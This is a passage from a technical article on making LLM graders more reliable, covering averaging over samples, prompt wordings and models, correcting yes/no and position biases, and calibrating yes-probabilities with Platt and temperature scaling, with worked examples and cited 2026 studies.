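Repeated sampling is more useful when the grader writes an explanation first or the interface hides its probabilities. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested it on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation and then rated each response from 1 to 10, at temperature 1. A single rating per response picked the correct one in 71.7% of examples, and the mean of eight ratings picked it in 81.5%. About 70% of the gain came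 from the first three samples. Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the service charged for the input once.

Much of this gain may come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error, and the tie rate fell from 20.4% with one sample to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, and a coin toss had settled it, accuracy would have been 81.9% with one sample and 83.8% with eight, a gain of 1.9 points. The real gain is larger if some ties involved more responses or left out the correct one. Yes-probabilities produce fewer ties, so averaging them will probably improve accuracy by less than ten points.

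Small models benefited most. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% accuracy for 1.2 times the cost of one rating from GPT-5.4. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for each type of task raised GPT-5.4's single-sample accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. Improving the prompt is therefore worth trying before paying for more calls.

When calls are limited, the builder has to divide them between repeated runs, wordings and models. Kishore uses the simulated ratings to compare several ways of doing this. He calculates each design's expected reliability, which is the variance due to real differences between responses divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

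| Design | Calls per response | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one model, one run | 1 | 0.74 |
| One wording, one model, five runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four wordings, one model, one run | 4 | 0.84 |
| Two wordings, two models, one run | 4 | 0.88 |
| Four wordings, three models, one run | 12 | 0.93 |

These figures depend on the variances that Kishore chose for the simulation, so they aren't evidence about real graders. A builder can do the same calculation with variances measured in a pilot.

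Voting can also make decisions worse. Feng and colleagues compared a single call with a vote of four calls, which used two wordings and showed the two responses in both orders for each. On 120 new items, always voting was about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than always using one call, averaged over eight settings. Tied votes gave no answer, and a grader that favours whichever response comes first often splits its votes two to two. Using earlier calls to choose between one call and voting in each setting did slightly better than always using one call. A grader that scores one text at a time has no order effect of this kind, and averaging its probabilities rarely produces an exact tie.

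### Averaging over different models

Different models might share fewer errors than different wordings given to one model. Liu, James and colleagues measured how errors correlate across six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using ten combinations of dataset and rating scale. The errors in the models' expected ratings had an average correlation of 0.78, or 0.71 within a selected group of three models. According to the variance formula, averaging all six models would reduce the typical error by about 10%, and averaging the selected three would reduce it by about the same amount with half as many models.

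Both correlations probably overstate how similar the models' errors are. The researchers measured errors against human ratings, so when a human rating is wrong, every model appears to make the same mistake.

Adding models didn't reliably help. Equal-weight log pooling of all six models had an average rank correlation of 0.304 with human ratings, below the 0.341 of the best single model, although that model was chosen with hindsight, separately for each combination. When a trained network chose the weights for each text, the correlation rose to 0.383. Across a larger set of 16 combinations, that method beat the best single model by 0.039 on average.

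The same paper has one small test of adding prompts, in which Liu, James and colleagues gave two models two more prompts each, making six graders. The average correlation between the graders' errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.405 to 0.388.

This gives a rough estimate of ρ for prompts given to the same model. Six graders form 15 pairs, of which 9 combine different models and 6 combine two prompts of the same model. If the pairs of different models still averaged 0.80, the same-model pairs must have averaged about 0.92 to bring the overall figure to 0.85. With ρ = 0.92, averaging over five wordings would reduce the typical error by only 3%.

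That estimate is a reason for caution, but it may not hold generally because it rests on two small models and expected ratings. Noise in the human ratings also pushes it up. The added prompts weren't neutral paraphrases either. One used a rubric and the other asked for a critical judgement, and in a separate check both did worse on average than the default prompt. Adding worse prompts would lower the results even if their errors were quite different.

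By contrast, Subasic and colleagues report that combining prompt wordings gave more reliable results than combining models or combining both. However, they compared reliability, and averages that share the same errors can agree closely and still be wrong.

### The closest test of averaged probabilities

No published experiment appears to have tested whether averaging the yes-probabilities of single texts over paraphrased prompts agrees better with human labels than using one wording. *Prompt Lottery* found gains from averaging printed ratings, but these lose information that a yes-probability keeps, so averaging may help yes-probabilities less.

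The nearest study is by Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*. GPT-4o chose the better of two images under 5, 10 or 15 paraphrased prompts, and they combined the probabilities it gave to each answer. They compared equal weights with weights learned from 5 to 50 labelled pairs. In the simpler learned method, which other researchers had developed for text, a wording's weight depends on the probabilities it gave to the correct answers:

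$$w_j \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \ln p_j(\text{correct answer to item } i)\right)$$

These weights quickly become unequal as the number of labelled items grows. If one wording's log probability for the correct answer is higher than another's by an average of 0.05 per item, the first wording gets 1.6 times the weight with 10 labelled items and 12 times with 50, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

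In their main comparison, this method classified the pairs slightly less accurately than equal weights. Slyman and colleagues' own method, which learns separate weights for different kinds of image, improved on equal weights by 1.8% in F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and reduced the calibration error by 36%. Learned weights can help calibration, but this result concerns choices between images and compares one kind of average with another. Equal weights are the better starting point for a builder with few labels.

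### Choosing the number of wordings and reporting the spread

A pilot shows how many wordings are worth using:

1. Prepare a checked paraphrase set of about eight wordings.
2. Score at least 100 labelled texts under every wording. Include enough texts with the rarer answer and some that score close to the threshold.
3. Calculate the variance across wordings for each text, average these variances over the texts, and take the square root. Call the result *d*.
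4. Decide how much uncertainty from wording is acceptable, and call it *t*. The number of wordings needed is (*d*/*t*)², rounded up.
5. Use the labels to check whether averages over more wordings actually perform better.

Suppose *d* is 0.12 and the builder wants the uncertainty to be at most 0.05. Then (0.12/0.05)² is 5.76, so six wordings are enough. If the scores are only for ranking, it doesn't matter that some wordings are stricter than others, as long as every text gets the same wordings, so the builder can subtract each wording's average score before the third step. If that lowers *d* to 0.08, three wordings are enough. This doesn't work if the program picks wordings at random for each text, because one text may get the strict wordings and another the lenient ones.

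The pilot may also show that wording hardly matters. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the choice among three prompts accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources, even though the prompts differed in strategy, not just wording. In that case, one wording is enough, and the money is better spent on more labels.

For the fifth step, the builder can draw random groups of one, three and six wordings from the pilot, average the scores within each group, and compare the AUROC. With 100 texts, a difference of 0.01 is probably noise. If the AUROC stops rising at three wordings but the result of the fourth step was six, the last three make the scores steadier but not more accurate. Steadier scores can still be worth the extra computation when a fixed threshold decides each case. The builder should pick the final wordings at random or test them on new labels, because the wordings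 that did best in the pilot did so partly by chance.

For the text with a mean of 0.748, a full report would be "0.75, standard deviation 0.24 across five wordings, range 0.40 to 0.97". Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.11, which estimates how much the mean would typically vary between sets of five similar wordings. It doesn't include error shared by all the wordings, so the true value can be much further than 0.11 from the mean.

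A missing score can also distort the mean. If the wording that gave 0.40 had produced an unreadable answer instead, the mean of the other four would be 0.835, and the text would look better only because a strict wording had failed. The report should state how many wordings gave usable scores. If one wording often fails, the builder should remove it for every text.

A large spread is a reason to have a person check the text, but a small spread doesn't mean the score is right. Lail and Markham used the variation among repeated ratings to predict which judgements were wrong, and got an AUROC of only about 0.60. Their ratings came from a single prompt, so the spread across wordings may predict errors better or worse. A test on the labelled pilot texts can show which is true for a particular grader.

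## Correcting a general lean towards yes or no

Some graders lean towards yes or no regardless of the text. Averaging over paraphrases of the prompt won't remove this lean if it appears with every paraphrase.

In the simplest model, a lean adds the same amount to every text's log-odds. The table shows how a lean of −0.85 (towards no) changes five scores.

| Score without the lean | Score with the lean |
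|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.656 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 |

The lean doesn't change how responses rank on a single question. But with a threshold of 0.5, the grader rejects every response that would have scored below 0.70 without the lean. The lean can also differ between questions and between models, which distorts comparisons between checklist items or between graders.

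A high share of no answers doesn't prove that a grader leans towards no. If 80 of 100 responses dodge the user's question, an accurate grader asked whether each response answers the question will say no 80 times.

### Braun's evidence for a lean towards no

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models. They worked on nine tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. For a contract clause, the five phrasings were:

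- What kind of clause is this? Just answer "Valid" or "Void".
- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

The models gave one answer to each prompt at temperature 1, so these results are sampled labels, not yes-probabilities. The table gives counts for the 3,394 English items. Picking the second option, such as "Void", means the same as answering no to "Is this clause valid?"

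| Model | Second option, two-option question | No to "Is this…?" | Change | No to "Do you agree…?" | No to "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | +190% | 1,115 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | +203% | 1,978 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | +144% | 837 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | +31% | 2,105 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | +70% | 1,977 | 1,476 |

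Changing the two-option question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. In the last column, "no" means agreement, yet four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had picked the second option. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means.

The last column doesn't support that conclusion, because the comparison uses the wrong baseline. Someone who says no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" thinks the clause is valid, which matches the first option. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option 2,915 times but said no to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times.

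The "agree" and "disagree" questions also test directly for a lean. A consistent model would answer no to exactly one of them for each text, so half of its answers would be no. The shares of no answers, in the order of the table, were 37%, 40%, 36%, 35% and 51%. On this test, four of the models leaned towards yes and GPT-4o had almost no lean.

The jump from the two-option question to the yes/no question may have another cause. The two-option question always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option could have kept the second option's count low. The models may also reject a claim more readily than they choose the opposite label.

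German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Depending on the model, the same change of question changed the number of no-equivalent answers by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. Each language had only one task, so the task could matter as much as the language.

### Why other studies find a lean towards yes

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short logic questions. In one question, models were told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether Savir will probably be there. The researchers measured a model's lean as its accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes, minus its accuracy on questions whose right answer is no. The score ranges from −1 for a model that always says no to +1 for one that always says yes.

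Fifteen models leaned towards yes and fourteen towards no, with values from +0.84 to −0.66. Even within one family, the direction changed with size. Qwen3 had a lean of +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, which gave many more no-equivalent answers when Braun switched to yes/no questions, had a lean of +0.03 here. Its accuracy was close to chance on every type of question, so a small lean doesn't mean a model is accurate.

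The order of the answer words also affects the model's answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten frontier models whether they approved or opposed a course of action in moral dilemmas, and varied whether the prompt listed yes or no first. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91 when yes came first. Of this, −0.70 was a bias against the word "yes" and −0.21 was a bias towards whichever word came last. Scoring some texts with both "Answer Yes or No" and "Answer No or Yes" is an easy way to check for the bias towards the last word.

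These studies differ in their models, tasks and phrasing, and in what they count as a lean. Braun compares two kinds of question, while Hasan and colleagues compare accuracy on two kinds of item. Someone building a grader therefore has to measure which way it leans with the actual model and prompt, rather than look it up.

### Subtracting the score of a neutral text

If a grader favours no regardless of the text, it should also favour no when the text has no content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) based a correction on this idea in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews and then "N/A" in place of a third. The model scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive, whereas an unbiased model would have given 50%.

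Their correction divides each answer's probability by the probability of the same answer for the neutral text, then picks the answer with the larger result. With two answers, this is the same as subtracting log-odds:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \ell_{\text{text}} - \ell_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose a grader gives a response a yes-probability of 0.45 and the neutral text 0.30. The log-odds are −0.201 and −0.847. Subtracting the second from the first gives corrected log-odds of 0.647, or a yes-probability of 0.656. Dividing the response's probabilities by the neutral text's gives the same result after rescaling. The yes value is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.50, the no value is 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.786, and 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.786) = 0.656.

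A corrected score is above 0.5 exactly when the original score is above the neutral text's score. The correction therefore sets a threshold without using labels, here 0.30 instead of 0.5. For one film-review prompt that leaned towards positive, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the gain depended on the choice of neutral text. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews and news topics.

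| Neutral text | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty text | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Correcting with any of these neutral texts was better than no correction here, but later work found cases where it does harm. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting with "N/A" pushed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, towards calling texts positive, which suggests that the model treats "N/A" as slightly negative. The paper also found that the subject matter can create a lean that "N/A" doesn't reveal. Asked whether a text was hateful, GPT-J favoured neither answer when the text was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words were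 drawn at random from the tweets it was meant to classify.

They therefore proposed using strings of random words from the dataset, each about as long as a typical text, and averaging over 20 of them. On three sets of tweets, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model scored 64.1 out of 100 on a measure of classification accuracy without a correction, 56.7 with "N/A" and 68.1 with the random words.

Tasks with two texts cause another problem. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question were "N/A", the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answered the question, probably because the two texts matched.

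A grader that checks whether a response answers a question also gets two texts, but here the correction has a more basic problem. An empty response doesn't answer the user's question, so a low score for it is correct and doesn't measure the grader's lean. If the empty response scores 0.02, subtracting the log-odds of that score raises another response's score from 0.10 to 0.84. Anyone who tries this correction should keep the user's message, test several neutral responses, and drop the method if their scores differ widely.

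The correction may also suit older models better than current ones. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested it on ten models and 279 tasks and found little or no gain in accuracy. It also made the bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models, which include most graders.

Two methods don't use the neutral text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) corrects numerical ratings by asking the model for random numbers and lowering the logits of those that come up too often. The equivalent for a yes/no grader would be to ask for a random yes or no, but that would miss any lean that comes from the grading question.

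Zhou and colleagues instead use the average score of the real, unlabelled texts. Their method assumes that the texts are fairly evenly split between yes and no. If 90 of 100 responses answer the question and the average yes-probability is 0.85, subtracting the log-odds of 0.85 lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.41, and the grader would reject a decent response because the others were good.

### Asking the reversed question

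A reversed question measures the lean on the text itself. Suppose a grader gives a maths answer a yes-probability of 0.45 for "Is this answer correct?" and 0.35 for "Is this answer incorrect?" Exactly one of these should be true, so the two should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.80. If the grader leans equally towards no on both questions, each yes-probability is 0.10 too low. Turning the second score around and averaging removes the lean:

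$$s_{\text{combined}} = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} + (1 - s_{\text{incorrect}})}{2} = \frac{0.45 + 0.65}{2} = 0.55$$

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives 0.552, so the choice hardly matters here. It matters more near 0 and 1, where a lean can't move a probability by 0.10 in both directions.

Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, this correction can change the ranking, because each text gets its own adjustment. It also doubles the number of calls. To save calls, a builder can ask both questions about only a sample of texts, average the two log-odds for each text, and average the results over the sample. The builder can then subtract this overall average from every later score. In the example, the log-odds are −0.201 and −0.619, so the estimate of the lean from that text is −0.41.

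The reversed question has to be true exactly when the original is false. A mediocre response is neither good nor bad, so a grader can correctly answer no to both "Is this response good?" and "Is this response bad?" The two probabilities of yes would then sum to less than 1 even if the grader had no general lean towards no.

The form of the negation also matters. In otherwise identical questions, Hasan and colleagues found an average accuracy of 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid", and 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a model may say yes to mean that the claim is correct. If a grader gives 0.90 to "Is this correct?" and 0.85 to "Is this not correct?" for that reason, the combined score is 0.525, even though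 both answers meant that the text was correct.

A grader that passes the reversed-question test with one set of answer labels can fail it with another. Huang tested GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning and found almost no overall bias when the answers were yes and no. When the answers were A and B instead, the model favoured whichever option meant yes, by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The builder should therefore run the test with the labels the grader will use.

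### Whether linked answers obey the rules of probability

The reversed question is one of several checks that need no labels. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran a larger set of these checks on JEV, the decision model used to score the household agents, and on Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 of the items, the three labels are that a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

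For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They calculated Qwen's yes-probability with the rice grader's formula, and separately asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers. The table compares the yes-probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" over 480 pairs.

| | JEV | Qwen, yes-probability | Qwen, written probability |
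|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with no to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with yes to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |

Qwen's yes-probability leaned heavily towards no, while the numbers it wrote leaned slightly towards yes, so a lean can depend on how the score is read as much as on the model. The median option mass was 0.97, so formatting doesn't explain the yes-probability's poor result. Doubtful cases alone don't explain it either, because the sums were about as far from 1 when Qwen was confident.

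When each of the three labels was asked about separately, the probabilities of yes should also have summed to 1, but the sums averaged 1.14 for JEV and 0.71 for Qwen. Builders who ask a separate yes/no question about each category therefore can't treat the results as shares of a whole.

Adding the reversed question reduced Qwen's average error but didn't remove it, because Qwen leaned towards no more strongly on the negated questions. One label in three applies, so an unbiased grader would average 0.333 on the direct questions and 0.667 on the negated ones. Qwen averaged about 0.238 and 0.498. Combining the two gives 0.370, which reduces the error from 0.095 to 0.037. The lean was stronger still on the "either of the other two" questions, where Qwen's average was 0.232 too low although they don't contain the word "not", so the lean measured on one question shouldn't be used to correct another.

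Answers can satisfy these rules and still be useless. For example, a grader that gives 0.5 to every question and its opposite passes the reversed-question test perfectly. Li and colleagues make the same point about a model that always answers 1/3 to the direct questions and 2/3 to the negated ones.

### How AnyJev corrects for label and position bias

AnyJev is software that gets JEV-style probabilities from ordinary open models by reading the next-token distribution. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software corrects for bias towards certain answer labels, such as Yes over No or earlier letters over later ones, and bias towards certain positions in the list of options.

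To correct the position bias, AnyJev moves the options through the list until each has been in every position, then averages their log probabilities. With two options, this takes two prompts. Suppose the options are "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the log-odds of yes for a text should be 0.4, but the grader adds 0.6 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The log-odds of yes are then 1.0 in this order and −0.2 with the answers swapped, so the mean is 0.4. Averaging log-odds, unlike averaging probabilities, removes the bias exactly if it adds the same amount for every text.

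Before averaging over option orders, reversing the list changed about 33% of answers on each of two tasks with 20 options. Averaging lowered this share to 14% on one task and 18% on the other, and accuracy rose for all eleven models on both. On a yes/no task about detecting malicious instructions, the share fell from 18% to zero. The zero is guaranteed because, with two options, the average already includes both orders. Accuracy on that task rose only from 72.0% to 73.3%, and of the seven models whose accuracy changed, only three improved.

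For the label bias, AnyJev uses the same kind of estimate as Zhou and colleagues, a running average over unlabelled texts, but removes only part of it:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \ell_{\text{text}} - 0.75\,\ell_{\text{average}}$$

With an average of 0.85, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.52 instead of the 0.41 that the full correction gives. The developers chose 0.75 using labelled data, so the method still relies on some labels.

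This correction raised accuracy on the yes/no task from 73.3% to 76.2%. But on a larger test of 46,320 decisions, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 67.6% to 65.6% for Qwen3-32B. The developers warn that the correction lowers accuracy when one answer is much more common than the others. A builder should test it on a few hundred labelled texts before using it. That many texts are also enough to fit a correction directly.

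## Calibrating the score as a probability

A yes-probability of 0.9 means the model has a 90% chance of starting its reply with "Yes". The proportion of responses with that score that answer the user's question may differ. Removing a bias toward "Yes" or "No" can bring the score closer to that proportion, but a grader without this bias can still give scores that are too close to 0 or 1, or too close to 0.5. A builder can use labelled texts to measure both errors and correct them together.

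Part of the mismatch comes from training. After training on web text, a model's probabilities reflect what people write, which may differ from what is true. Later training that rewards the model for printing correct answers can make these probabilities more extreme. Suppose yes is the right answer for 70% of a certain kind of response, and the grader can't distinguish them from the other 30%. If it answers "Yes" with probability 0.7, it is correct on average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, but if it always answers "Yes", it is correct 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability towards 1, although the calibrated score is 0.7.

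### Measuring calibration on ten responses

Suppose a person labels ten responses and finds that four of them answer the user's question.

| Yes-probability | Responses | Number that answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the responses into bins by score. In each bin *b*, it takes the gap between the mean score and the share of positives, then averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of responses:

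$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar s_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

With bins 0.2 wide, the five highest scores fall in the top bin. Their mean is 0.93, but only 60% of those responses answer the question, so the gap is 0.33. From highest scores to lowest, the other occupied bins have gaps of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.255.

A low ECE doesn't make a grader useful. If four of ten responses deserve a yes, a grader that gives all ten a probability of 0.4 has an ECE of zero. Many papers also calculate ECE by comparing the probability of whichever answer the model chose with the model's accuracy. This version can hide a bias toward yes, because a grader whose yes-probabilities are all too high is overconfident when it says yes and underconfident when it says no, and the two errors can cancel.

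The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the label, where the label *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A response that scores 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors if it answers the question and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The sum over the ten responses is 2.4175, and the Brier score is the mean, 0.242. Lower is better, and for any one text the expected score is lowest when the grader gives the true probability. Some papers add the squared error on "no" as well, which doubles the result and gives a range from 0 to 2.

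Assigning every response a probability of 0.4 would score 0.240, slightly better than this grader. The grader's AUROC is 0.79, so its scores do contain information about which responses are better, but they are on the wrong scale.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

The standard repair keeps the grader as it is and transforms its log-odds ℓ with an intercept *a* and a slope *b*:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\ell)}}$$

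Software chooses the *a* and *b* that make the labels most probable, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\right]$$

where $s_i$ is the calibrated score. This is logistic regression with the log-odds as its only input, and it is also called Platt scaling. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the builder has to replace them first, for example with 0.001 and 0.999.

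For the ten responses, the fit gives an intercept of −1.53 and a slope of 0.81. The last column shows temperature scaling, a simpler method.

| Original score | Number that answer | Slope and intercept | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
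| **Brier score: 0.242** | | **0.177** | **0.214** |

The intercept corrects a bias towards yes or no by adding the same amount to every text's log-odds. Here it is negative because the grader tends to give yes too high a probability. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by shrinking the log-odds towards zero, and a slope above 1 corrects underconfidence by stretching them. After this fit, an original score of 0.87 becomes a calibrated score of 0.5.

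Because the fit uses labels, it doesn't mistake a batch of mostly good responses for a lean, as corrections based on unlabelled texts can.

The AUROC stays at 0.79 because a positive slope keeps every pair of responses in the same order. Calibration therefore can't correct a wrong ranking, and the response that scored 0.95 without answering the question still shares the top score. A negative slope reverses the order and usually means someone has swapped the yes and no labels or the grader does worse than chance.

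The improvement in the table is overstated because the calibration was fitted and tested on the same ten responses. A builder should fit on one set of labelled texts and measure ECE and the Brier score on another.

Temperature scaling leaves out the intercept and divides the log-odds by a fitted temperature *T*, which is the same as using a slope of 1/*T*. The best temperature here is 2.7. Scaling makes the scores less extreme, but a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, so it can't remove a bias toward yes or no. The mean score after scaling is still 0.58, although only 40% of the responses answer the question. The method suits comparisons averaged over both orders, because averaging removes most of the position bias.

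### How many labels a fit needs

For texts near the middle of the scores, the standard error of the calibrated log-odds is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\overline{p(1-p)}}}$$

where the bar means an average over the labelled texts and *p* is each text's calibrated probability. In the example, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.17. With 100 similar labels, the standard error would be 0.24, enough to turn a calibrated 0.50 into 0.44 or 0.56. With 400, it would be 0.12, and the range would narrow to 0.47–0.53. Scores far from the middle are less certain.

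Each label is less informative when positives are rare. If only one text in twenty is positive and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.04, 400 labels are about as informative as 100 were before. A sensible minimum is a few hundred labels, including at least several dozen of the rarer answer.

Checking the calibration takes more labels than fitting it. With 100 texts spread over ten bins, the share of positives in each bin can easily be off by 0.1 by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated grader would have a measured ECE of about 0.10, or about 0.03 with 1,000 texts, so small differences in ECE between graders are often due to chance.

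### When the texts change

A calibration fitted to one kind of text can fail on another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures to JEV, the decision model that scored the household agents' steps, using small sets of labelled items from RewardBench and two other benchmarks. JudgeBench has pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct, and HaluEval has answers that the evidence may or may not support.

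| Benchmark | Fitted temperature | An original 0.90 becomes | Log loss on new items, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.192 → 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.449 → 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.62 | 0.496 → 0.304 |

The fit minimises log loss, so lower is better. The fitted temperature improved log loss on HaluEval but worsened it on RewardBench and JudgeBench, even though the new items came from the same benchmarks as the items used for fitting. The likely cause is too few labels, since the RewardBench fit used 64 pairs and the JudgeBench fit used 32. The temperatures also differ so much that using one task's temperature on another would be risky.

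The effect of a change in the share of good responses is easier to predict. Suppose a builder calibrates a grader on a set in which half the responses answer the question, then uses it where only 10% do. If the distribution of scores within each group, good and bad, stays the same, the correct log-odds fall by ln 9, or about 2.2, for every response. A calibrated 0.90 should then be 0.50. The builder can fix this by changing only the intercept, but has to know the new share.

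Pooling different datasets can hide calibration errors. Suppose a grader gives 0.7 to every response in two equally large datasets, one with 90% good responses and the other with 50%. Its ECE is zero on the pooled data but 0.2 on each dataset. Guo and colleagues used JEV to detect alignment failures in other models. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), JEV's ECE in that work was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168.

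Refitting sometimes cannot help. Li and colleagues had JEV judge 200 general responses for made-up claims without a reference. It agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, close to chance, but gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.91. When its confidence was used to detect its own errors, the AUROC was 0.498, also close to chance. Refitting on these responses could only have pulled the scores towards 0.5.

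### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

*Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) summarises research from 2022 and 2023 which found that models trained only to predict text could give reasonably calibrated probabilities, and that instruction tuning could make them overconfident. Some of that research also found that when instruction-tuned models wrote out probabilities as numbers, those numbers were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

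Recent open models can still be very overconfident. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on decisions such as whether a message is phishing. Gemma 4 31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, but was right on only 73.9% of them all. It therefore gave a wrong option that high a probability on at least about 13% of questions.

Geuter and colleagues also found Gemma 4 31B overconfident. They labeled each question's options with letters and read the letters' probabilities. The letters together had 99.99% of the probability, so formatting didn't cause the overconfidence. For yes/no questions, the best temperature was 7.2, which turns a score of 0.999 into 0.72.

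Reasoning can make overconfidence worse. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. Its Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 even though its accuracy improved.

A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, can also be poorly calibrated. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.204 for option probabilities from the base version of Qwen3.5-4B. Kev-4B, a decision model trained from it, had an ECE of 0.058.

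### Decision models and what is public about them

TypeSafe, an AI company, released JEV in September 2026. JEV accepts a text and one or more questions, each with a yes/no answer, a list of options or an ordered scale, and returns a probability for every option. TypeSafe's founder says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that the company trained JEV with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The name suggests a reward for accurate probabilities, unlike the reward for correct printed answers described above. Tang and Zheng note that JEV's architecture, training data and reward are not public.

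JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimals, from 0.01 to 1.00, so recalibration can't separate items that round to the same score. Across the three benchmarks in Li and colleagues' test, JEV gave its chosen answer a probability of 1.00 on 2,332 of 4,850 items, and was right on 97.8% of those.

OpenAI's Decisions API offers the same three types of question and also accepts images. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the API as built with GPT-6 Luna and dates its general release to October 22. Willison's *Release* (2026) gives the API's price as 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for JEV. Neither service charges for output.

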